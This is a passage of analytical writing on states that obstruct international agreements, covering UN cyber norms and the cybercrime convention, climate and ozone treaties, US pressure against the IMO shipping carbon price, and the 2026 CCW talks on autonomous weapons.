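Later American findings make stealth look more plausible. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting commercial theft. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Some of the break-ins went through firms that manage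 other companies' computer systems, which gave the hackers access to many victims at once. China denied the charges and accused Washington of fabricating them.

Some of the work had apparently moved from army units to the ministry and its contractors, who were harder to catch. By late 2018 China and the United States were also in a trade war, and China had less to lose by annoying Washington. The evidence does not cleanly separate these explanations, but it suggests that a specific promise backed by a believable threat restrained China more, at least for a while, than the UN norms restrained Russia.

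### The expert talks collapse

A fifth group of UN experts, which began work in 2016, tried to settle how international law applies to cyber operations but disbanded in June 2017 without a report. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that the laws of war apply online and that a victim state could defend itself and take countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful acts intended to make an attacker stop. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and license unilateral punishment, and Russia and China reportedly agreed. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm the law seemed to think they could act in cyberspace without limits.

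In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel processes on cyber norms. A Russian resolution set up a working group open to every UN member, and an American one set up another small group of experts. Many states voted for both. The split did less harm than it might have, because both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. Governments have since built rival institutions for AI as well.

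Russia and China have a serious argument that Western states shaped the rules to suit themselves. They have long wanted a binding treaty, or at least a code of conduct centred on sovereignty. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in July 2026 that Russian authorities regard the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs as the greatest danger. In their view, Western states wanted voluntary norms that left their own operations alone, and then wanted legal language that would justify retaliation based on their own intelligence. Russia and China can cite Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. A Chinese state newspaper, quoted in *Redline Drawn*, said the leaks had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The 2015 pledge also favoured the United States, since it banned the kind of spying that hurt American companies most and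 allowed the kind that American agencies did well.

Western governments answer that existing law applies and that nobody could verify a new treaty. They also say that Russia's idea of "information security" covers what people write and read, so a treaty on Russia's terms could give censorship a legal basis.

The complaint about self-interest is partly fair, because the United States got the infrastructure norms it wanted and the right to retaliate is worth most to states with strong cyber forces. But the infrastructure norm protects Russia's power grid as much as Ukraine's, and Russia's expert agreed to it. Wanting a stronger rule is also an odd reason to break a weaker one. The Soviet Union's record under the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a binding rule does little when nobody can inspect.

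### The cybercrime convention

Russia had more success with a cybercrime treaty. Most Western states use the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia refused to join, partly because one clause allows investigators some access to data stored in another country. In 2019 the UN General Assembly approved Russia's proposal to draft an alternative by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, and it adopted the finished text in December 2024. More than 60 states, including Russia and China, signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union, but the United States did not.

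The main objection concerns surveillance. The convention requires governments to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if the crime has nothing to do with computers. Human rights groups fear that governments which punish dissent or homosexuality that severely will ask others for evidence against critics and minorities. Technology companies worry that the convention's offences could cover security researchers who probe systems for flaws. Supporters answer that many developing countries had no part in writing the Budapest Convention and need help with investigations. The text also allows a state to refuse a request it considers political persecution, and Iran's attempts to remove human rights safeguards failed. The effect of those safeguards will depend on the governments handling the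 requests.

So Russia was hardly a spoiler here. It wanted a treaty and accepted one that differed a good deal from its own draft.

### The permanent UN mechanism

The working group's successor agreed in July 2025, after four years of talks, to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body (Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*). The body, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism, holds one plenary session and one week of thematic meetings each year, and a review conference at the end of each five-year cycle.

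At the first session of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security, in March 2026, Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated, and insisted that the mechanism take every decision by consensus. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia, Iran, China and others also wanted all members to approve the officials leading the two thematic groups, while most Western states and many developing ones wanted López to choose them. The session ended without agreement on how to appoint these officials or on the agenda.

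By July the members had adopted an agenda without objection, and López had confirmed Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the thematic groups. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained about the procedure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, but no one blocked it. The groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

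Any state can still keep a company, university or campaign group out of the talks by objecting to its accreditation. Under the rules set out by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the objecting state does not have to give a reason, and only a consensus can overturn the objection. States objected to several organisations in 2026. Some governments say such objections deprive the talks of expertise, while others say they keep the talks from becoming politicised. A state can also use them to exclude the outsiders most likely to present evidence against it.

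The underlying disagreement has changed little. The EU wants to put the eleven norms into practice. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the Russian industry association NAIIS calls progress towards binding obligations the mechanism's most important function. Russia has good reason to keep this forum going, because it can argue for a treaty there and the forum has no power to investigate anyone. Russia's approach to the norms resembles that of a state that secretly cheats on a treaty and is content to leave it in force.

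### Do broken norms still help?

Defenders say the norms are useful even when states break them, because other governments then have a shared basis for blame and sanctions. The 2015 report makes a version of this claim, that norms let the international community "assess the activities and intentions of States".

In July 2020 the EU imposed its first cyber sanctions, and its targets included the GRU unit it held responsible for NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts. In March 2026 it sanctioned companies based in China (Agence Europe, *EU adopts sanctions against two individuals and three entities responsible for cyber-attacks*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU and Britain announced their first joint package, as TNW's *The EU has stopped sanctioning Russian hackers* reports. Both blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have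 left 500,000 people without power. They took about seven months to assign blame, whereas Britain and the United States had taken more than four years after the first Ukrainian blackout.

It is hard to say how much of this the norms made possible. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions under their own laws. The American indictment of the GRU officers alleges computer fraud, wire fraud and identity theft, and prosecutors could have brought those charges without the norms. Investigators have also had a decade of practice, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made European governments much readier to accuse it. The norms probably help most with countries that are not close US allies, which may find it easier to criticise a breach of a rule they endorsed than to side with Washington. But this advantage has been modest so far, because the accusations over NotPetya and Poland came mainly from Western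 governments.

The claim is weakest on deterrence. If the EU and Britain are right about Poland, Russia attacked a power grid again ten years after endorsing the norm against such attacks, and nearly eight years after several governments publicly blamed it for NotPetya. Some states may have held back because of the norms, but this is hard to show because there is no record of attacks that never happened.

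## Climate and ozone treaties, and the 2025 vote on shipping emissions

Countries face no penalty for breaking the UN's cyber norms, and the main climate treaties have done little to penalise states that stay out or leave. The United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol. Canada left it in 2011 without penalty, and in late 2025 President Trump was again withdrawing the United States from its successor, the 2015 Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia has stayed in the climate talks and, according to its critics, spent thirty years slowing them down. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave governments a reason to join by restricting trade with countries outside it. In October 2025 the United States instead used economic pressure to discourage cooperation, threatening countries that supported a carbon price on shipping.

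### Why leaving a climate treaty is cheap

Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". In November 2025 a White House spokesperson said that the United States would not adhere to climate agreements that did not serve the American people, as Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. That month, for the first time in 30 years, the United States sent no senior officials to the annual UN climate talks.

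Leaving Paris on these grounds does not make the United States a spoiler towards it, and treaties generally allow members to leave. Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements, including Paris and the ozone treaties, and found that they mainly set terms for a single state's exit. None listed conditions for ending the whole treaty.

The economist William Nordhaus explains why states have so little reason to stay. In the model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a country bears climate damage in proportion to its share of the world economy. If it acts alone, it will choose a carbon price of

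price = (its share of world output) × (worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide)

Suppose a ton of emissions does $25 of damage. A country with a tenth of the world economy bears $2.50 of that, so it will cut a ton only if that costs less than $2.50. In a world of ten such countries, the average carbon price is a tenth of what it should be. With the real distribution of national incomes, Nordhaus estimates the figure at about 12 percent.

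Countries can do better by forming a coalition that counts the damage to all its members, but large coalitions fall apart. Under his assumptions, each member of a coalition of *m* identical countries cuts emissions *m* times as much as it would alone and gains *m*² units, where one unit is what a country gains, after costs, from its own cuts when it acts alone. If one member leaves, the others cut a little less, and the leaver gains 2(*m* − 1)² + 1 units while paying for hardly any cuts itself.

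| Countries in the coalition | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 163 |

Only coalitions of two or three countries hold together. If there are ten countries and none cooperates, each gets 19 units, so all ten would much prefer the full coalition. But each would rather free ride by leaving while the other nine continue to cooperate.

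Real governments can also punish each other over time, for instance by polluting more if others do. Nordhaus doubts that this helps much when many countries are involved, because the punishment also hurts the countries that carry it out.

### Saudi Arabia and the consensus rule

Saudi Arabia gets about 70 percent of its export income from oil and gas, so it stands to lose from a climate treaty that works, whether or not it joins. In *Striving for No*, Depledge (2008) described its conduct as systematic obstructionism, meaning that it used delaying tactics against the negotiations as a whole, not just on one or two issues.

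Saudi Arabia's most lasting success concerned the voting rules of the UN climate talks. When governments were designing the talks in the early 1990s, Saudi Arabia and its allies in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, rejected any form of majority vote. UN bodies normally allow decisions by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, according to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023). The parties have never settled the question, so they still take almost every substantive decision by consensus. In these talks, two or three determined countries can usually stop a decision, though one alone may not be able to.

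In 1996, the consensus rule allowed a small minority to block a recommendation. The chair of a committee wanted to recommend the latest scientific assessment as a basis for urgent action. In a show of hands, more than 100 countries agreed, but the committee dropped the paragraph because 11 objected, most of them OPEC members.

Saudi delegates also hold up matters they care little about to gain on ones they care about more. The most important of the latter is "response measures", the talks' term for the harm that climate policy might do to economies such as Saudi Arabia's. The delegation has tied this to aid for countries threatened by storms and rising seas. Donors do not want to compensate oil exporters, so the aid has moved more slowly. Morten Flisnes, whose work Depledge and colleagues cite, counted 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. The count excludes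 closed meetings and gives a minor procedural complaint the same weight as a refusal to negotiate.

Saudi Arabia's delegation has been equally active at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In the panel's most recent round, Saudi Arabia had every reference to emissions from fossil fuels removed from one summary, arguing that the working group's mandate covered emissions but not their sources. In 2018 it joined the United States, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let the climate talks "welcome" a report on 1.5°C of warming. Its chief negotiator, Ayman Shasly, said that the word would give the report legitimacy. In such disputes, governments attack the evidence for a treaty before anyone has agreed what the treaty should require.

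Saudi officials defend their position openly. "Oil and gas is something good for humanity," Shasly told the board of a UN climate fund, according to E&E News' *U.S. ‘love affair’ with Saudi Arabia delays climate action*. In 2018 he said the country needed perhaps 15, 20 or 30 years to stop using fossil fuels. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia’s senior negotiator Ayman Shasly steps back from climate talks* reports that oil revenue pays for free healthcare, education and fuel subsidies. The government also presents a slower transition as fairer, though a study by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung finds a substantial gap between the country's net-zero ambitions and its actions. Many developing countries tolerate the Saudi approach, partly because rich countries have broken promises to them and partly because it eases the pressure on them to cut their own emissions.

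These are real interests, and a country that depends on oil can reasonably ask for time. But Depledge and colleagues report that the Saudi delegation tends to stay quiet when the talks are already stuck for other reasons, such as a dispute between the United States and China. This suggests that it wants delay and is not only bargaining hard, since a government that wanted better terms would have little reason to stay quiet while the talks were stuck.

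Saudi Arabia does not block every agreement, however. In December 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said "Absolutely not" when asked whether he would accept a phase-down of fossil fuels (Harris, 2023). Days later, under heavy pressure from small island states and the Emirati hosts, Saudi Arabia accepted a text on "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The prince then described the agreement as an "à la carte menu", according to The Business Standard's *Saudi Arabia is a ‘wrecking ball’ in global climate talks*.

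Depledge and colleagues propose replacing consensus with a seven-eighths majority. If 200 countries voted, blocking a decision would take 26 of them, so the 11 objectors of 1996 would have lost. But the countries that benefit from the present rule would probably have to consent to changing it.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer members comply. As more countries joined, staying out became the worse choice.

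Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the treaty costs a country 6 units, and that staying out costs it 1 unit for each member it can no longer trade with. The country is better off outside when the treaty has four members but better off joining when it has seven, and its joining makes staying out more costly for the next country. If the fund pays half the cost of compliance, four members are enough to make joining worthwhile. But if compliance cost 200 units, the country would stay out even if every other state had joined. An oil exporter may see a strict climate treaty in roughly this way.

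According to Nordhaus, the economist Scott Barrett reviewed a wide range of environmental treaties and found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. The successful treaties included what Nordhaus calls external penalties, which countries impose through some other relationship, usually trade.

The ozone treaty also tested whether outsiders could verify compliance. Papers published in 2018, 2019 and 2021 described how air monitoring revealed unreported emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China and later saw emissions fall after enforcement. Unlike the medical records that the KGB could confiscate at Sverdlovsk, this evidence was beyond a government's reach once the air had left the country. But monitoring could only expose the problem, and someone with authority over the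 sources still had to stop them. The case is therefore encouraging about detection, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a government is determined to protect a violation.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes adding the external penalty to climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and each would decide whether to reach it through a tax or tradable permits. They would put a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from countries outside the club.

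He prefers a single price to national emissions quotas like Kyoto's because quotas lead to endless bargaining over shares. If three countries split a gain of 300 units equally, two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, so no division is stable.

The uniform tariff on all goods is meant to make staying out expensive. Many economists would prefer to tax only the carbon emitted in making each import, but Nordhaus finds that this would persuade hardly any countries to join. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

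To test the idea, he built a model of 15 countries and regions that compares what each gains from joining with what it saves by staying out. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts, but a fairly low tariff on outsiders produced high participation as long as the carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that a 3 percent tariff gave outsiders a strong incentive to join when the carbon price was $25 a ton.

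If the United States stays out of the club, it emits about 800 million more tons a year, which does $16 billion of damage to other countries. If every other region is in the club, the penalty, a 2 percent tariff, costs the United States $10 billion a year. Across all 15 regions, the damage to others comes to $124 billion and the penalties to $102 billion.

The tariff also has an advantage over most sanctions, which hurt the countries that impose them. When Europe restricts Russian energy, for example, European consumers pay more. A small tariff can leave the country that imposes it better off, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. Members would therefore have a reason to carry out the threat, and enforcement is often the weak point of a treaty.

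That advantage depends heavily on outsiders not retaliating. In the model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year by being the club's only member and taxing imports from everyone else. The European Union and China seem very unlikely to accept this. If they answered with tariffs, the gain would shrink or disappear, and some members might decide that the club was not worth a trade war. Nordhaus saw the problem and wanted governments to amend international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. But a large state that opposed the club would have no reason to accept the amendment, and it could retaliate anyway.

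Bourany (2024) finds that a larger club has to settle for a lower carbon tax to keep more countries in. Nordhaus assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare, which leaves out ideology and party politics. A president who regards climate policy as a fraud may not respond to a loss of $10 billion as the model predicts.

The club is best suited to free riders, who need only a modest push. It would probably not win over Saudi Arabia, but it would remove its veto, because the members could set their price among themselves. Proposals to ban imports from states outside an AI agreement, or to deny them chips, rely on similar reasoning.

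### Threats against supporters of the shipping plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by majority vote. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the agency's members set a target of net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 they approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard that tightens over time and charge ships that miss it. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. The vote was 63 to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Formal adoption was due in October.

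The United States set out its objections in August in the Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). Four cabinet secretaries called the plan a global carbon tax on Americans, levied by an unaccountable UN body. They said it would raise prices and help China by requiring expensive fuels that nobody could yet supply at scale and excluding liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American companies lead. They warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the plan passed.

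A week before the meeting, the administration listed possible penalties for supporters of the plan, including visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. It called the plan a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations".

Nine diplomats told Friedman and colleagues that the private threats went further. American officials reportedly warned an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would not be able to disembark at American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly phoned several governments himself. Eight European sources separately said that national delegates had reported threats of personal consequences, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*.

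The White House and the State and Energy departments denied that anyone had intimidated or personally threatened diplomats. All the accusers were anonymous, so the personal threats are hard to confirm, but the administration published its threats against governments. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said afterwards that officials had heard that approval was a foregone conclusion and "decided to lean in". He had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in an AFP interview published by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years.

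On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, so that members could "take a pause and choose unity", according to the trade publication Riviera. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that eight countries did not attend. Most EU members opposed the delay, but Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, abstained. Russia, China and the big oil exporters supported it.

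The motion needed 54 votes, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted the other way. Some countries that had backed the plan in April voted for the delay, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). American threats quite likely moved at least four votes, but they can't explain every change. China had also voted for the plan in April, and threats about visas are unlikely to have swayed Beijing. A State Department official gave the milder explanation that cooperation between the United States and Saudi Arabia had made it easier for countries with reservations to vote against the plan. The two explanations are probably true of different countries.

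Nordhaus's model helps to explain why small states were easy targets. The world shares the benefit of one more vote for the plan, while an American port fee falls on the country that cast the vote, so each supporter would like the others to take the risk. A secret ballot might have protected small states, but it would also have hidden their votes from their own citizens.

Supporters also worried that narrowly winning an adoption vote might not be enough, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could overturn the result by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive.

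The United States simply withdrew from the Paris Agreement, but it threatened other countries to stop them from adopting the shipping plan. It probably treated the two differently because it expected Americans to pay the shipping charges whether or not their government agreed to them. That is an understandable reason to oppose the plan, but threatening third countries is what a spoiler does, and the administration has openly said that it set out to defeat the agreement.

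### The talks in 2026

The plan was still largely intact after a round of negotiations that ended in early September 2026, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers, according to Schuler (2026) in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. But the next working group produced no agreed text, and several delegations now argued that the pollution treaty the plan would amend could not include compulsory payments.

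The IMO had reserved Friday 4 December for resuming the adjourned session and voting. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), on Monday of that week it gave the day to its regular environment committee instead, so members could not vote on adoption. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), Dominguez said that members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the detailed rules and arrange verification.

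The committee approved an outline for a new text that is weaker in several ways, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. The original plan had two levels of emissions target, with charges that depended on which level a ship missed. The outline starts with a single level, to be split in two at an unspecified date, and leaves the targets open. Under a new option, based on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, shipping companies that miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate said that no one really knew how this option would work.

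The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027. The United States still rejects any compulsory charge and proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would cover liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

Most countries still supported the core of the original design, including the two levels and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They have now conceded a good deal without any commitment from the main opponents to accept the result. The new text may satisfy those opponents if they only want better terms, but the concessions have achieved nothing if they want no carbon price at all. The April meeting should give some indication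 of which they want. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main fights and that the remaining differences may be insurmountable. The island states had already compromised once, since they originally wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said they were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice.

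## How the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons were blocked

The main forum for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single country can block one, whereas delaying the carbon price on shipping took 57 votes. When the forum met in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules. After five days and most of a night, they settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding.

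### The forum and the proposed protocol

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, describes autonomous weapons as those that find, choose and attack targets by themselves once switched on. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. The CCW is mostly a framework, with its detailed rules set out in five protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and binds only the countries that accept it.

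*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003. Magnus Løvold followed the 2026 talks in unusual detail and writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

None of the main proposals specified what a sixth protocol would prohibit. Supporters broadly wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

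### The September report

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising a single text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this text was already good enough to negotiate from, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties' annual meeting that November did little to speed up the talks. It was scheduled for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

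By September 2026, 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties, just over half. But on the last day of the experts' final session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the chair dated their report 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

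The report kept a description of the weapons, a statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the experts dropped references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. They also narrowed the legal basis from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation that also attributed the changes to the two countries, citing three sources and documents.

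Turkey had a narrower worry and put on record that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research and industry, or require countries to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Counting the majority

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, which allowed 25 days of talks and required a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee in November, then suggested a slower version with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

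On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A milder resolution the year before, which mentioned only "future negotiation", received 156 votes in favour.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. The 163 countries asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want a binding one and about a dozen that oppose one. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put support for binding rules at about 100 countries.

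The talks required consensus, so the supporters had to win over Russia. The two-thirds rule that the chemical weapons inspectorate uses would have made 100 votes out of 128 easily enough. The seven-eighths majority that Depledge and colleagues propose for the climate talks would have required 112 votes if every party voted, so the supporters would have needed another dozen countries.

### The dispute over observers

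*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the trouble started the week before the conference. Two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and one on explosives left behind after wars, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would accept an agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under its terms, the whole slot would have to stop if any party complained about a speech.

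Russia's terms would have affected every observer, including campaign groups, but the target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of abusing its observer status. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, replied that Russia was asking for "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected to the terms.

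The same dispute disrupted the first day of the review conference, Monday 16 November, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Delegates got around Russia's veto by negotiating informally behind closed doors. This allowed talks to continue that week but excluded the EU and the campaigners, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico.

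This episode is fairly weak evidence that Russia set out to wreck the talks on autonomous weapons. Russia held up the meetings on old mines and unexploded shells just as readily, and its quarrel with the EU is genuine. But closed meetings suited any government that wanted to weaken the text without being observed.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to the wording.

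| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
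| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. At two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were deleted. Løvold's account relies partly on unnamed sources in a closed meeting, but it agrees with the agency reports where they overlap. Reuters also attributes the weaker result to Russia's opposition.

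Negotiators announced a deal under which the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that applies humanitarian law to lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will do the drafting and have until 2028 to present their results. The agreed text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Turning the result into a protocol would require another consensus decision, so Russia and the United States can block it again.

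Løvold slightly overstates the result in writing that the two countries got what they had sought, because the United States had asked for five years and got two, and neither country managed to exclude a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that it could be viewed less favourably. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Stop Killer Robots had urged them beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol.

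### Is existing law enough?

The main argument against a protocol is that the law already covers these weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists this view among the options delegations discussed in earlier expert talks. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. It applies to every weapon, so an army that cannot use an autonomous weapon lawfully may not use it at all. The United States has argued this for years. It adds that better sensors and software could make strikes more accurate, and that a ban might therefore lead to more civilian deaths. Israel has made much the same argument, and Britain and Russia have also said that existing law is sufficient.

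The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts part of this. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the commander remains responsible for making sure that any use of force is lawful. But the law does not specify how much the commander must know about when, where and at what a weapon will fire. Someone who launches a weapon that will pick its own target an hour later has to judge the attack in advance, and can do so only if the weapon is predictable. Russia and the United States could say that the duty to judge each attack already implies that the weapon must be predictable. If so, they would have lost little by keeping the word "predictability" in the September report, and its removal makes their argument less convincing.

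Hinds also objects on moral grounds, calling it a "moral red line" to let an algorithm decide who lives or dies. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. Existing law does not settle the moral question, and the experts had removed the reference to ethics.

The opponents have practical interests as well. Russia is at war, and there are reports of autonomous weapons killing civilians in Ukraine. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the countries with the technology are the reluctant ones. Many of the treaty's supporters have no such weapons and would lose little by banning them, but they also have serious reasons for wanting a ban. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Humans still controlled those drones remotely,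 and the treaty's supporters want rules before that changes.

Some governments took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey joined the United States and Israel in resisting binding rules. However, none of those four had voted against the October resolution.

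China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify. They would have to be lethal, act with no human involvement, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations. This position lets China support a treaty in principle without giving up much. It did not vote against the October resolution, and Løvold does not blame it for weakening the text.

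### Which of them were spoilers?

Russia and the United States were both spoilers of a binding protocol, since they openly worked to stop other states from negotiating one. Both had voted against the resolution in New York, and the United States offered an alternative. The American delegation that stopped the biological weapons protocol in 2001 was similarly open about its opposition.

Russia and the United States did more than oppose a rule they think harmful. A CCW protocol binds only the countries that accept it, so they could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead, they blocked rules that other countries wanted for themselves. They may have feared that a widely accepted protocol would become customary law, or make allies reluctant to fight alongside their autonomous weapons. A government that sincerely disagrees with the rule has reason to worry about either outcome,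 but a state that only wanted to keep its own freedom of action would have been a hold-out, staying outside the protocol without blocking it.

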